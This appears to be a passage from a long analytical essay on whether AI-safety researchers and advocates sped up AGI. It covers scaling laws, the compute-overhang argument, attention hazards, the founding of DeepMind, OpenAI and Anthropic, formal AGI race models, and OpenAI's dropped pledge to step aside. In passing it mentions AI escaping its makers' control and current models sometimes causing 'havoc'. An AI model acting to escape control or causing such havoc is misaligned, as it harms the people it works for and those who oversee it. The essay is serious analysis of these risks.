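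Some of the paper's advice was also wrong. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most extra computing power for a larger model and relatively little for more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. Rivals who had followed the earlier advice had built models that were too big for the amount of text they trained on.

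Ngo originally cited the paper as evidence that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even research that would obviously accelerate AI. A reader replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and that a well-placed source had said some years earlier that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's view because Amodei led the team and was the paper's senior author. He still suspected that the source was being too kind to Amodei, but he retracted the claim. Amodei's position remains unclear, since the evidence that he opposed publication is second-hand.

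The delay in publishing the results may have slowed rivals, but it didn't slow OpenAI, which could act on them before they were published. Anthropic's history of the period dates the discovery to 2019 and describes it as part of the justification for training GPT-3.

Others might have found the same thing. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had already reported power laws for language models and several other systems in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). Their paper didn't start a race. OpenAI added a much wider range of measurements and, a few months later, a very large model that showed what the curve could mean in practice.

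### DeepMind and Gopher

DeepMind's most senior researchers, by contrast, expected AGI to come from agents that learned by acting in an environment. Ngo, who joined in 2018, recalls a secretive "AGI team" that trained AI systems to control characters in simulated worlds. One of these worlds, Gaia, was meant to imitate parts of evolution, with agents hunting and eating each other. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. As far as he remembers, the only people at DeepMind working on language in 2018 and 2019 were also using game-like environments.

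Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a paper called "Language Is Enough". Demis Hassabis thought language was of limited use to a system with no experience of the real world. Irving answered that the people who wrote the text had plenty of such experience, and that the text contained much of what they had learned. Mallaby adds that Irving knew OpenAI had models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't say so openly, but he warned his new colleagues that they had to improve. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, which eventually had 280 billion parameters.

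Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance" towards DeepMind's change of direction, whereas Hao gives more credit to GPT-3, which she says convinced DeepMind to put more resources into the approach Irving was recommending. On either account, the usual defence that somebody else would have done it is weak, because Irving was a safety researcher from OpenAI and safety researchers there had pushed for GPT-3.

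Hao goes further and argues that the race to build gigantic models could only have started at OpenAI, with its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo thinks this is wrong because computing keeps getting cheaper, so other companies could eventually have afforded to build such models. He also thinks Hao often tries to "score points" against the technology industry. Hao told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to her book.

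Manheim, in *How OpenAI - and Sam Altman - Fumbled the Biggest Tech Lead in History*, says OpenAI was "effectively alone" in large language models through 2021, which is a little too strong. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020, though both came after GPT-2 and were far smaller than GPT-3. Hao reports that researchers at Google and Meta asked for more computing power after seeing GPT-3, and that their bosses mostly refused until ChatGPT came out. Without OpenAI's safety researchers, scaling therefore seems more likely to have been delayed by a year or two than permanently or not at all.

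### The overhang argument

Some safety researchers argued that the scaling work's effect on timing could be a benefit rather than a harm, because early progress uses up an "overhang" of available but unused computing power.

If nobody discovers that scale works until chips are cheap and plentiful, a company could go from a weak model to a dangerous one very quickly by using hardware that already exists. If people discover it earlier, they have less hardware, and each further step takes longer. Christiano compared an area with unusually low investment to "dry tinder". He also thought it would be much safer if the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, since a very expensive run is harder to scale up suddenly.

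According to this argument, dangerous AI will arrive sooner, but the world will spend longer with models that are nearly dangerous, when a month of research or politics may achieve the most.

There was good reason to think an overhang existed. In 2018 OpenAI calculated that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and grown more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, the traditional rate of chip improvement known as Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold. Developers therefore got most of the increase by using more chips for longer rather than waiting for better ones.

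Suppose the world's computing stock can do 1 unit of AI work in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, 8 in the fourth and 16 in the fifth, and that getting from nearly dangerous AI to dangerous AI takes 12 units. If the world reaches the nearly dangerous stage at the start of year three, the remaining work takes two years, because 4 + 8 = 12. If it reaches that stage at the start of year five, the same work takes nine months, because the computing stock can now do 16 units a year.

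The early start brings dangerous AI forward by nine months, from month 57 to month 48, but it lengthens the nearly dangerous stage from 9 months to 24. The world loses 24 months before that stage and gains 15 months in it, which is worthwhile if a month in that stage is worth at least 1.6 times as much as an earlier one. Many people who work on AI safety would readily accept that.

### Investment and faster software

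The example assumes that the computing stock grows at the same rate whatever AI researchers do. This table changes that assumption. In every row, starting early loses the same 24 early months, and the last column shows how much more valuable a late month has to be than an early one to make up for that loss.

| What changes | Dangerous stretch, early start | Dangerous stretch, late start | Late months gained | Required value of a late month |
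|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | 9 months | 15 | 1.6 times |
| Early demonstrations quadruple the stock, with no such boom after a late start | 9 months | 9 months | 0 | no value is enough |
| The stock quadruples in both cases | 9 months | 2.25 months | 6.75 | 3.6 times |
| Better software makes the original stock six times as productive in both cases | 6 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 | 5.3 times |

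The second row shows the main problem, which is that impressive models attract money that buys more chips. Ngo notes that AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. If spending like that made the stock of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, for example, it would be 39 times as large after four years, compared with a factor of four from Moore's law. One reader of Ngo's post, who had once found the overhang argument extremely convincing, now doubted that a four-year delay would have made later progress much faster.

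Defenders can reasonably reply that a late start would have caused a boom too. Investors would have rushed in whenever they first saw what the models could do, and their money would have bought better chips. This case, shown in the third row of the table, restores some of the benefit, but less than half of that in the original example. Another reader thought chip factories were already at capacity, so extra money couldn't produce much more hardware quickly. If so, a boom adds less to the stock of hardware whenever it comes, and the outcome is closer to the first row.

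Ngo complains more broadly that people used overhangs to justify speeding up whatever they already wanted to work on. Some defended faster software progress by saying hardware would be the limit, and others defended more investment by saying something else would be. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". He remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a computing overhang. He later learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which is very hard to reconcile with that argument.

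In 2026 the dispute shifted to whether AI might soon accelerate its own development without needing many new chips. Forethought, a research organization, calls this a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems find better training methods and designs, and the better systems that result find further improvements. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen. But many people who once worried about a hardware overhang now take it seriously, and he argues that this makes their position incoherent. If software alone can drive the remaining progress in AI, then using up the overhang early just brought everyone closer to the explosion. Sam Marks, who disagrees with Ngo about much else, found this persuasive and said that the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

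Another participant thought Ngo had misunderstood the argument. In their view, everybody had agreed that early work would make the intelligence explosion start sooner, but it would then take longer, because AI systems doing research with fewer chips can run fewer copies of themselves and fewer experiments. A third agreed in principle but thought the timing had been close to the worst possible, because AI might start improving itself just as hardware investment was growing fastest, and long before anybody had exhausted the overhang.

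OpenAI's experience somewhat supports the view that software research still depends on hardware. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents (Fortune, 2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that experiments per active researcher reached a record that month, and that OpenAI linked this partly to having more computing available. The article adds that computing could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

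In the last row of the table, the early start still makes the dangerous stretch four times as long as the late start does, so faster software doesn't refute the overhang argument. But everything happens so quickly in this case that the early start gains only four and a half months, while it still loses two years. The overhang argument is valid, but it justifies scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3 only if late months are worth several times as much as early ones and the resulting boom didn't add too much hardware.

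### Whether language models were the safer route

Another argument for scaling didn't depend on overhangs. Ngo recalls people at DeepMind saying that language models were a safer path to AGI than the company's usual approach of training agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks. An agent that learns from scratch in a simulated world may develop goals and ways of thinking that people can't recognize. A language model starts by imitating human writing, so it at least begins with human concepts and can explain itself in words.

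Ngo thinks this was mostly a rationalization. He points out that safety researchers at all three leading companies scaled up language models and then added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is odd for people who were afraid of reinforcement learning. That isn't quite fair, because someone could reasonably fear an agent that learned everything from rewards and still be comfortable using a little reinforcement learning to adjust a model that had learned mostly from human text.

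The prediction has held up fairly well. Marks believes language models are safer than what developers might otherwise have built, and gives several reasons. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, although he concedes that they sometimes cause "a medium amount of havoc". They often reason in ordinary language, which people can read and monitor. They are also useful for tasks with no simple score, such as investigating why another AI system misbehaved. An agent trained only to win games might have had none of these advantages. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of this to luck.

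The two routes have also become harder to separate. Since 2024 developers have used much more reinforcement learning to teach language models to solve difficult problems and act as agents. These models are still trained on human text first, but rewards now shape far more of their behaviour than they did in GPT-3 or the first ChatGPT. That start in human text becomes less reassuring as reinforcement learning changes more of how a model reasons.

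The original decision to scale would be easier to defend if language models had simply replaced agents trained by reinforcement learning, because speeding them up might then have led the world towards a safer kind of AI. Instead, language models supplied the general knowledge that such agents had lacked, and Ngo now thinks they were a crucial bottleneck for AI progress as a whole. Scaling them may therefore have brought powerful agents closer, even if language models are the safer starting point.

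## Warnings about AGI and the people they drew to build it

DeepMind and OpenAI already existed when their safety researchers began scaling language models, and people who warned that AGI could be catastrophic had influenced both companies. Their warnings reached founders and investors, some of whom decided they should build AGI themselves.

Anyone who warns about AGI claims not only that it would be dangerous but also that it is possible, would be enormously powerful and may be fairly near. Some listeners dismiss the danger but believe the rest. Others believe all of it and conclude that someone responsible should build AGI before someone careless does. Listeners in either group may end up working on AGI.

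Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, called this type of risk an *attention hazard*. Drawing attention to an especially potent idea can increase risk even if the idea is already public. For example, a government that talks mainly about defending against viral attacks tells its enemies that viruses make promising weapons. Bostrom discussed only true information, so a completely correct warning can still do harm.

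He had enemies in mind, whereas the warnings about AGI mostly influenced people who sympathized with them. But he also wrote that his own field's efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, although "one likes to believe" that they usually help. He also didn't think silence was an easy solution, because clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire when people infer that a secret must be valuable.

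### How DeepMind found its first investor

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, got interested in AGI through an optimist, the futurist Ray Kurzweil. According to TIME, Legg was a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and decided there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He began a PhD in 2003 and titled his thesis "Machine Super Intelligence". It won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of AI.

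Legg knew about those dangers before he co-founded DeepMind. On Halloween 2009 he spoke about superintelligence to 50 people in London and finished with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Wood (2009) described it two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. In 2011 Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, though he thought wider awareness of it might set off an arms race. At DeepMind he wanted to hire people who didn't find AGI "completely bonkers", as many did, so he would talk to job applicants about how soon it could arrive and what could go wrong, to see how they reacted.

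Legg met Hassabis in 2009, and they founded DeepMind the following year with Mustafa Suleyman. Few investors would pay for AGI research at the time. One possible exception was Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley billionaire who funded the Singularity Institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited so that he could meet Thiel, according to *1843* (2019), *The Economist*'s sister magazine. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis had been one of the world's best young chess players, and he planned to get Thiel's attention by talking about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million in DeepMind.

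Thiel doesn't seem to have invested out of fear. He had told the 2009 summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity (the point at which machines overtake human intelligence) taking too long to come. Mallaby writes in his history of DeepMind, as quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", though he shared its view that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI. The AI-risk community therefore probably didn't give DeepMind's founders the idea of building AGI, but it did give them access to one of the few people who would fund it.

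Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, is a better example of an attention hazard. About two years after Thiel's investment, Musk told Hassabis over lunch that he wanted to colonize Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines could follow people there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk was speechless because he hadn't thought of this, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

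Musk then boasted to Larry Page, Google's chief executive, about his investment in DeepMind, which may have helped prompt Google to buy the company in 2014. But Page had also seen DeepMind's software play Atari games, and Google was already spending heavily on AI researchers, so it might well have bought DeepMind anyway.

### Why Altman and Musk started OpenAI

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI much smarter than people could escape their control. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

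Three months later Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection on LessWrong. The longer extract in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that he also suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and its staff would receive start-up-like pay. In June he sent Musk a plan for a lab that would try to build the first general AI and make safety a central requirement, and Musk agreed to it.

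Altman was making the replaceability argument, treating the arrival of AI as fixed and asking only who should build it. The email is better evidence of his motives than a press release, since he wrote it privately and before there was a company to defend. But he was also pitching to a rich man known to fear AI, and may have chosen his reasons to appeal to him.

Metz and colleagues write that OpenAI was founded soon after a quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, when Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. The quarrel may have made Musk more determined, but Altman had proposed the project by email two months earlier.

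In August Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX. By the end of the year he was backing OpenAI, and Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed. Musk still feared DeepMind after OpenAI launched. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote in a 2016 email that appears in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

In February 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman thought AGI would be safest if it came early and developed slowly, so he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

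Altman was needling one of his harshest critics, and "more than anyone else" is hard to believe of someone who invented none of the methods. But Metz and colleagues independently support his claim about DeepMind, and few people know better than Altman why OpenAI began.

Musk himself said in July 2026 that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total dominance of AI, and that founding it had unintentionally sped up the race (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). He isn't a neutral witness, since he owns a competing AI company and, two months earlier, a jury had rejected his $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

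### Recruitment and the Lightcone offices

Warnings also reached thousands of people who would never found a company but might work for one. From August 2021 Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, ran offices in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. Some 500–600 people used the offices, which cost about $1.4 million a year. Lightcone closed them in March 2023, partly because its leader, Habryka, thought they might be making the world worse.

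In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) published the messages they had sent to explain the closure to the people who worked there. Habryka thought the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said he would feel better about a world where none of them existed. He had come to believe that a main effect of talking about alignment was to "make more people get really hyped about AGI". Learning about the risk didn't seem to him to make people hesitate to race. He also suspected that people who think about AGI all day are better at building it than the average AI researcher, though he recognized that the community might just attract unusually clever people who are open to strange ideas.

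The collapse of FTX also influenced the decision. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors until customers' money turned out to be missing in late 2022. Habryka thought the fraud reflected habits common in the wider community, and he no longer wanted to help that community grow indiscriminately. His colleague Ben Pace also complained that running two sites took a lot of time, that newcomers increasingly seemed to want well-paid jobs and contacts, and that few new collaborations had come out of the offices.

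One reader asked what the founding of OpenAI, more than seven years earlier, had to do with an office in 2023. The question is fair, because past harm doesn't show that the next hundred visitors will do any. Habryka would presumably answer that the pattern was continuing. He worried that Anthropic's plan amounted to doing a lot of capabilities research and trusting its leaders to behave better than their competitors. But he wrote only that the work was likely enough to be harmful that he couldn't justify the effort, and he admitted that some of his gloom might come from watching his social world become more professional. The closure shows that well-informed insiders took the possibility of net harm seriously enough to act on it, but it isn't much evidence of how large the effect was.

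### What belongs in the accounts

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, took the opposite view of recruitment. Its capacity-building team, which pays for university groups, courses, conferences and other ways of bringing people into the field, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal (2026) argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that such work is badly underrated. Persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety roughly doubles your lifetime impact, and Bergal thinks this is easier than it sounds.

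Bergal's main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working, or likely to work, on global catastrophic risks. Asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organization that the team funded. University groups came first, at 25%, while 11% named Yudkowsky's writing and 4% named Bostrom's. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* also relies on a Coefficient Giving survey to argue that AI safety would have grown much less without deliberate recruitment.

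Bergal warns that the sample came partly from groups that do this kind of recruiting, and that respondents knew who was asking. The survey also targeted people doing useful work, which is a bigger problem for judging the net effect. Someone who read Yudkowsky at 17, became excited about AGI and set out to speed up its development would probably not have received a questionnaire.

In the comments on the post, one person wrote that, loosely speaking, capacity-building had produced DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if these count, it had probably been "strongly net negative to date". Habryka replied that this was plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the AI companies against the movement must credit it just as broadly, including for its long public record of worrying about AI and for being one of the few places people turn to when they want to know what to do about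 it. Habryka thought these might be worth more than the acceleration. Bergal agreed, and suspected that without the movement, people would have faced the same dangers with less awareness of them and less time to prepare usefully.

The rule is sound, but replaceability reduces the credit as well as the blame. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, dismissed Legg's forecast for years. Both changed their minds in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and began predicting human-level AI within 5 to 20 years. If impressive systems can alarm people like them, some of the wider concern would have come without the movement, though later and with fewer worked-out arguments.

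The rule also cannot settle what to fund next, because the good and bad effects may come from different projects, as Habryka thinks they often do. His rough test is whether a project mostly sends people to places where they will have an incentive to build more powerful AI, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening.

### Counting recruits

Some participants tried to estimate the effect of recruitment by looking at the jobs people take. One imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, with a training programme adding 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1, but the world wouldn't necessarily be safer, because the 500 extra capabilities researchers would also bring AGI closer.

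Suppose AGI is ten years away at the original pace, and that progress depends only on the number of capabilities researchers. The extra 500 capabilities researchers bring AGI forward by nearly six months. But by the time it arrives, the world has still done 43% more safety research than it otherwise would have, because safety started from a small base.

In practice, more than half of recruits seem to go into safety. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, has found that about eight of its alumni take safety jobs for every one who takes a capabilities job. If 1,000 recruits divided that way, the 111 who joined capabilities would bring AGI forward by only 1.3 months.

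One participant objected that the job titles could mislead, because research that makes today's models behave well may help companies build stronger models without helping to control them. Some of the people counted as safety researchers may therefore belong in the capabilities count. The averages also hide rare cases. If one of the 1,000 recruits founded a company that drew another 2,000 people into capabilities research, AGI would come almost 20 months earlier still, which is 15 times the effect of the other 111 put together. The criticism of DeepMind's and OpenAI's founding is about this sort of rare case, so it still stands even if the average effect is good.

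### How much sooner?

Deep learning would have taken off without anyone's warnings about AGI. In 2012 Hinton and two students published a paper on a neural network that recognized everyday objects with surprising accuracy. Baidu offered them $12 million to join, and Hinton decided to hold an auction. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind all bid, and Google won at $44 million. The three large companies could see the work was valuable without a theory of superintelligence.

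But few large companies were openly trying to build AGI. The warnings helped inspire that goal and attract some of the early money, while the methods and many of the people came from deep learning. One of Hinton's two students, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded OpenAI.

Thiel liked investing in DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was so unfashionable. By late 2012, Mallaby reports, he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, and Google and Facebook were trying to buy it. So if Yudkowsky had never introduced Hassabis to Thiel, DeepMind might have found its money roughly two or three years later, or sooner if Hassabis had reached Thiel some other way.

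It is harder to argue that another company would have taken OpenAI's place. Altman founded it because he worried that Google might build AGI first, and this worry would have been much less pressing if Google hadn't owned DeepMind. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer disagrees, because Altman and Musk seem to have started one for reasons unrelated to competition with China, the usual explanation.

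Without the warnings, a reasonable guess is that companies devoted to AGI would have been founded one to three years later. AGI itself would probably have been delayed by less, because an overhang would have built up in the meantime. This delay also overlaps with the year or two by which language models might have scaled later without OpenAI's safety researchers, since their work there depended on OpenAI existing. Adding the two delays together would therefore count some months twice. At an illustrative 0.1 percentage points of risk per lost month, the wider concern about AI would have to cut the risk by 1.2 points to make up for a year of acceleration.

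### The Einstein–Szilard letter

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Leo Szilard had helped draft. The two physicists warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and urged the United States to speed up its own research.

Germany never came close to building a bomb. The United States tested its first in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. The Soviet Union had its own by 1949. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Musk, who feared DeepMind, was also racing a rival whose progress he could only guess at. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom warns that a country with a commanding lead in conventional weapons might harm itself by rushing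 to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could.

The letter also shows how easily a famous warning can get too much credit. Roosevelt first responded by setting up a committee, which got $6,000 for experiments. The American effort became serious only in 1941, after British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible. Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI may also look larger than it was, because a warning makes a better story than a field that was already growing.

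But Einstein and Szilard asked for more research and eventually got it, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom weren't asking anybody to start an AGI company. The letter came only months after scientists in Berlin discovered fission, and the feared rival was a government about to start a world war. In 2015 nobody knew how to build AGI, and the rival was Google. An atomic bomb stays under the control of whoever builds it, so having one before Germany did offered some protection. Bostrom's book was about AI that its makers might not be able to control, and winning a race to build such AI offers much less protection.

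## Companies founded to make AGI safer

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI's founders six years earlier, they feared AGI and wanted to build it more safely.

Their theory is that a careful developer at the frontier can do things outsiders can't. Its researchers can study the most capable models. It can adopt safety standards that rivals feel they have to match, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Governments may also listen more to a company that builds the technology than to people who only worry about it. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" and that it had to be on the cutting edge.

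A careful developer has to keep up with its rivals to have any influence, but keeping up gives them more reason to hurry.

### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus precaution finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

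A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s·e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

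*s = µ / (e·n)*

or at full precaution if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about the safety of an AI it will probably never finish.

With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams produce a disaster 50% of the time and three teams 67%. The risk with two teams also rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, or everybody's. Adding teams can lower the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

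*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes "doom" less likely but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. The firms race even then because, as Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Winning then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100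 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if the others will build it regardless, a firm that drops out can expect −80, while a firm with a one-in-three chance of winning can expect −60.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources make AGI safer when it arrives, because firms spend more on safety as well as on speed, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. Investing in a careful company might therefore reduce the risk or increase it, and an investor would need to know whether the market is above or below the critical number.

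Results differ across other models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds a "suicide region", in which firms rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. But Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes all of them less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 model with two other economists, so the disagreement comes from the models' assumptions rather than from rival groups of researchers. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can produce a race to the bottom, but may also lead firms to wait for a rival to take the first risks.

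Gan (2026) quantified a race between companies whose AI systems are starting to speed up AI research in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. This table compares his results with the formula from Armstrong and colleagues at *µ* = 1, when nobody knows anyone's capability.

| Competitors | Disaster risk, Armstrong and colleagues, *e* = 1 | The same, *e* = 0.5 | Catastrophe risk, Gan |
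|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 53% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 81% |

The levels in the last column aren't forecasts, because Gan chose his inputs to give three racing labs a 75% risk, a figure he took from another group's scenario. The step from two competitors to three is more interesting, and it is large in every column.

### When the extra competitor is careful

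The competitors in the table all behave alike, but the founders of a safety-minded company intend to behave differently. The equations in *Racing to the Precipice* also cover this case. If two ordinary teams, with *µ* and *e* at 1, are joined by a third that always takes full precautions, the third wins less than 4% of the time, the other two become very slightly less careful, and the risk of disaster stays at about 50%. A head start worth half a unit of capability raises the careful team's chance of winning to 23%, but the other two respond by cutting their precautions from 0.5 to 0.38, so the risk falls only to 47%.

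Gan's model gives a similar result. If one of his three labs slows its research to the pace that would be best for the whole industry, the other two put 35% of their computing into research instead of 50%. The risk is then 57%, fairly close to the 53% for a race between two labs.

In these models, an extra company that is careful does little good or harm, while one that races like the others does a lot of harm. Any large benefit has to come from things the models omit, such as safety research that rivals can use, standards they copy, or laws that the company helps to pass. The models also treat safety purely as a competitive disadvantage, although RLHF shows that it can improve the product. They also leave out what the founders would have done otherwise. If Amodei's group had stayed at OpenAI, there would have been one fewer competitor, but OpenAI would have been stronger.

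There is a little experimental evidence on whether rivals follow a careful player's example. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 people for a game in which a safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately but raised the risk of a setback at the end. The results didn't support either of the preregistered hypotheses, which concerned the level of risk and people's attitudes to it. Exploratory analysis found that people made unsafe moves more often after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. A careful company might therefore encourage its rivals to be careful too, but make them less careful if it takes the lead. This is weak evidence about companies, though, because the players were strangers in a short game.

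### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's founders knew about the danger of a race. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it was worried about a competition "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. This would typically apply if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

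This was an unusual promise for a company to make, and a third competitor that kept it would become an ally again at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI would be the judge of whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI. The same charter committed it to staying at the cutting edge, so any rival close to AGI would probably be one it had been racing for years.

Hao reports that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 alarmed Google's leaders, who responded by declaring a "code red" and merging their two main AI groups. She also reports that Chinese companies and investors began funding very large models only after they saw ChatGPT. However much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT, OpenAI's decision to release it helped start the kind of race the charter had warned about. Three months after the release, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise to assist other organizations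 as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

OpenAI's promise to step aside had disappeared from its statement of principles by April 2026, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026). The new version, *Our principles*, instead describes working with others to solve serious safety problems before going further, and promises to be open about any future changes to the principles. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company had also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, the situation the promise was written for, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing.

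### The 2017 grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also predicted, with good foresight, that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

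Open Philanthropy also thought a partnership would make safety work more respectable and give researchers better careers in it. It disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic. The people assessing OpenAI were unusually close to the people running its research, though this doesn't show that the grant was a mistake.

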